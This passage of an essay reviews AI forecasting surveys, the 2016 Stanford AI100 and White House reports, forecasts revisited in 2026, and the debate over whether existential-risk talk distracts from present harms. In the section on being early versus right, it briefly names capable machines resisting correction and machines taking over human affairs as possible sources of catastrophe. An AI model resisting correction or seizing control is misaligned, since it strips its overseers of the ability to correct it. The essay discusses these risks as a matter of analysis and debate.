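The dates in these surveys are much less reliable than they appear. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer put an even chance 40 years away. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the median answer was 90 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do all the tasks could also do all the occupations, and the second date cannot sensibly be later than the first.

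The gap was even wider when respondents gave probabilities. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would do every task within 20 years, but a 0.01 percent chance that they would do every occupation. The blog Slate Star Codex discussed the results in 2017 and concluded that the experts contradicted one another "and quite often themselves".

The answers about catastrophe may be just as sensitive. Later surveys of machine-learning researchers gave varying results:

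- In 2019, the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 2 percent, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers 296 researchers.
- In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from the campaign around Yudkowsky and Soares's book.
- In AI Impacts' third survey, half gave at least 5 percent to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

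Thomas Dietterich, who had signed the 2015 open letter, objected to the last of these. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that merely asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He has a point about small numbers, because someone who has never thought about the question and does not want to answer "zero" may write 5 percent, and nobody can tell that answer from a considered one.

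The surveys cannot show how likely catastrophe is, because the respondents had no similar events to judge from. They do show that concern extended beyond philosophers and celebrities. Some computer scientists had been concerned decades earlier. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and America. According to Müller and Bostrom, he asked some of them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of them thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial.

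### The official verdicts of 2016

Two official reports appeared that autumn, and both mostly supported Ng's view. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study, covered the effect of AI on a typical North American city by 2030. According to a summary of Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to in the near future. It recommended that governments acquire technical expertise and spend more on research into fairness, security, privacy and the social effects of AI.

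Russell and Bostrom could have agreed with the panel's statement, because it addressed only what was "imminent". The panel's 17 members also included Etzioni and Rodney Brooks, two of the best-known sceptics, so its verdict was not independent of the position they already held.

Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* quotes the panel's view that it was "not too soon" to debate how people should share the wealth of an economy dominated by AI, although no such economy existed in 2016. The panel evidently found future inequality easier to discuss in advance than future loss of control.

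In October 2016, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In the covering letter, two of President Obama's advisers wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match broad human intelligence within 20 years. The council's technology committee acknowledged that an intelligence explosion was possible and might leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

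The committee reasoned that the right policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It thought governments could best prepare for speculative risks by dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems they already had, while funding some research on the long term. This was a sensible plan for 2016, when a government worried about superintelligence would have had little to regulate. But the two sets of policies sometimes differ. The prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute has sought since 2025, for example, makes sense only if the fears are justified.

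The council's dates are hard to reconcile. To illustrate how governments might track progress, it cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Anyone who accepted both that figure and the covering letter would have to believe that nearly all of that 50 percent chance fell between 2036 and 2040.

Obama told *Wired* that some precaution was prudent. If general AI was three to five decades away, he said, later generations could "see it coming and figure it out". He was assuming that the warning would be clear and come early enough.

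In a 2020 article, which the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises, Etzioni proposed that such a warning could come from fully self-driving cars, AI doctors or programs that pass limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation. He thought it would be too late for a warning once a machine passed the full test. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, and in 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that a language model had passed a version of the full test. Civilisation has survived, so passing the test was a poor sign of immediate danger. The episode suggests that people may agree on a warning in advance, see it, and then decide that it did not mean much.

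### The forecasts ten years later

The researchers of 2016 were far too cautious about some abilities and too optimistic about at least one other. On average, they gave AI an even chance of being able to routinely find and prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals by around 2060. By late 2026 AI systems had settled famous open problems, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though these were mostly problems that people had already posed. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as quickly as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could do so then.

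More recent forecasters have also mostly underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and models had reached 94 percent by September.

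This record has not led forecasters to agree. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave much earlier dates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's authors all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a good deal. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

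The two groups' dates are more than twenty years apart, and the real gap is probably wider, since beating top experts at nearly everything sounds harder than beating good professionals at office work. The institute's panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which may explain part of the difference. Todd's findings give some reason to discount the later dates, but less reason to accept the earlier ones, because he scored predictions about revenue and test results, not about replacing human researchers. The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts quickly. Before this update, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

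Ng's objection has become hard to defend on either forecast, and few people who follow the field would now compare the problem to crowding on Mars. If safety research takes 25 years, work begun in 2026 will be ready in 2051, which leaves no time to spare even on the forecast of the panel's experts. The fellows Etzioni surveyed may still be right, since "more than 25 years" from March 2016 means after March 2041.

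### Being early is not the same as being right

It would be a mistake to infer from this that the people who worried in 2016 were right about the harm. The risk of catastrophe from superintelligence by a given year is roughly

P(it arrives by then) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives)

Suppose someone in 2016 thought superintelligence had a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it arrived, a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk was then 2 percent. If recent progress persuades them to raise the chance of arrival to 90 percent, the risk rises to 4.5 percent. But they have learned nothing yet about the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives, which depends on whether objectives omit things people value, whether capable machines resist correction and whether people catch mistakes in time.

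Fast progress could raise or lower the chance of catastrophe. If machines arrive sooner, people have had less time to prepare, which makes catastrophe more likely. But the progress came through language models, which usually understand what people mean, and this removed one of the expected difficulties. Someone in 2016 may therefore have been right about how fast progress would be and wrong about whether engineers would manage the danger, or the other way round.

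### Does talk of superintelligence distract people?

Some critics thought that discussing superintelligence early did harm by drawing attention away from damage that AI was already doing. Ng argued that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs to software (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (*Nature*, October 2016), the researcher Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made the best-known case that fears about the future effects of AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. Hospitals and courts were relying on such systems, yet there were no agreed methods for assessing their lasting effects on the people subject to them. ProPublica's study of risk scores was one of their examples.

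Another example was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It usually worked well but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so its records rarely showed them needing further treatment, and the program classed them as low risk. Crawford and Calo argued that understanding this error required studying the hospital's rules and how its staff produced the records, as well as the program. They called this wider study *social-systems analysis* and wanted researchers from law, sociology, anthropology and other fields to take part.

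The usual reply is that people can study both kinds of risk, and the research agenda attached to the 2015 open letter covered both. The two subjects also overlap. The pneumonia program does well by its own measure and badly by the one people care about, which is what Russell feared on a larger scale.

This reply shows that the two kinds of work are compatible, but they can still compete for foundations' grant money and parliamentary committees' time. Whether one crowds out the other is an empirical question, and for years both sides argued about it with almost no evidence.

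Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge of distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the results. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about present harms, such as bias, or about the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

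Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, they were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of one danger drives out fear of another. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from years of news coverage, and the experiments measured only what people said immediately afterwards. Money and working hours are also more limited than worry, and Crawford and Calo were complaining mainly about researchers, who have to choose what to work on. To test that complaint, someone would have to track grants, appointments and legislation over several years to see whether work on present harms shrank where interest in superintelligence grew.
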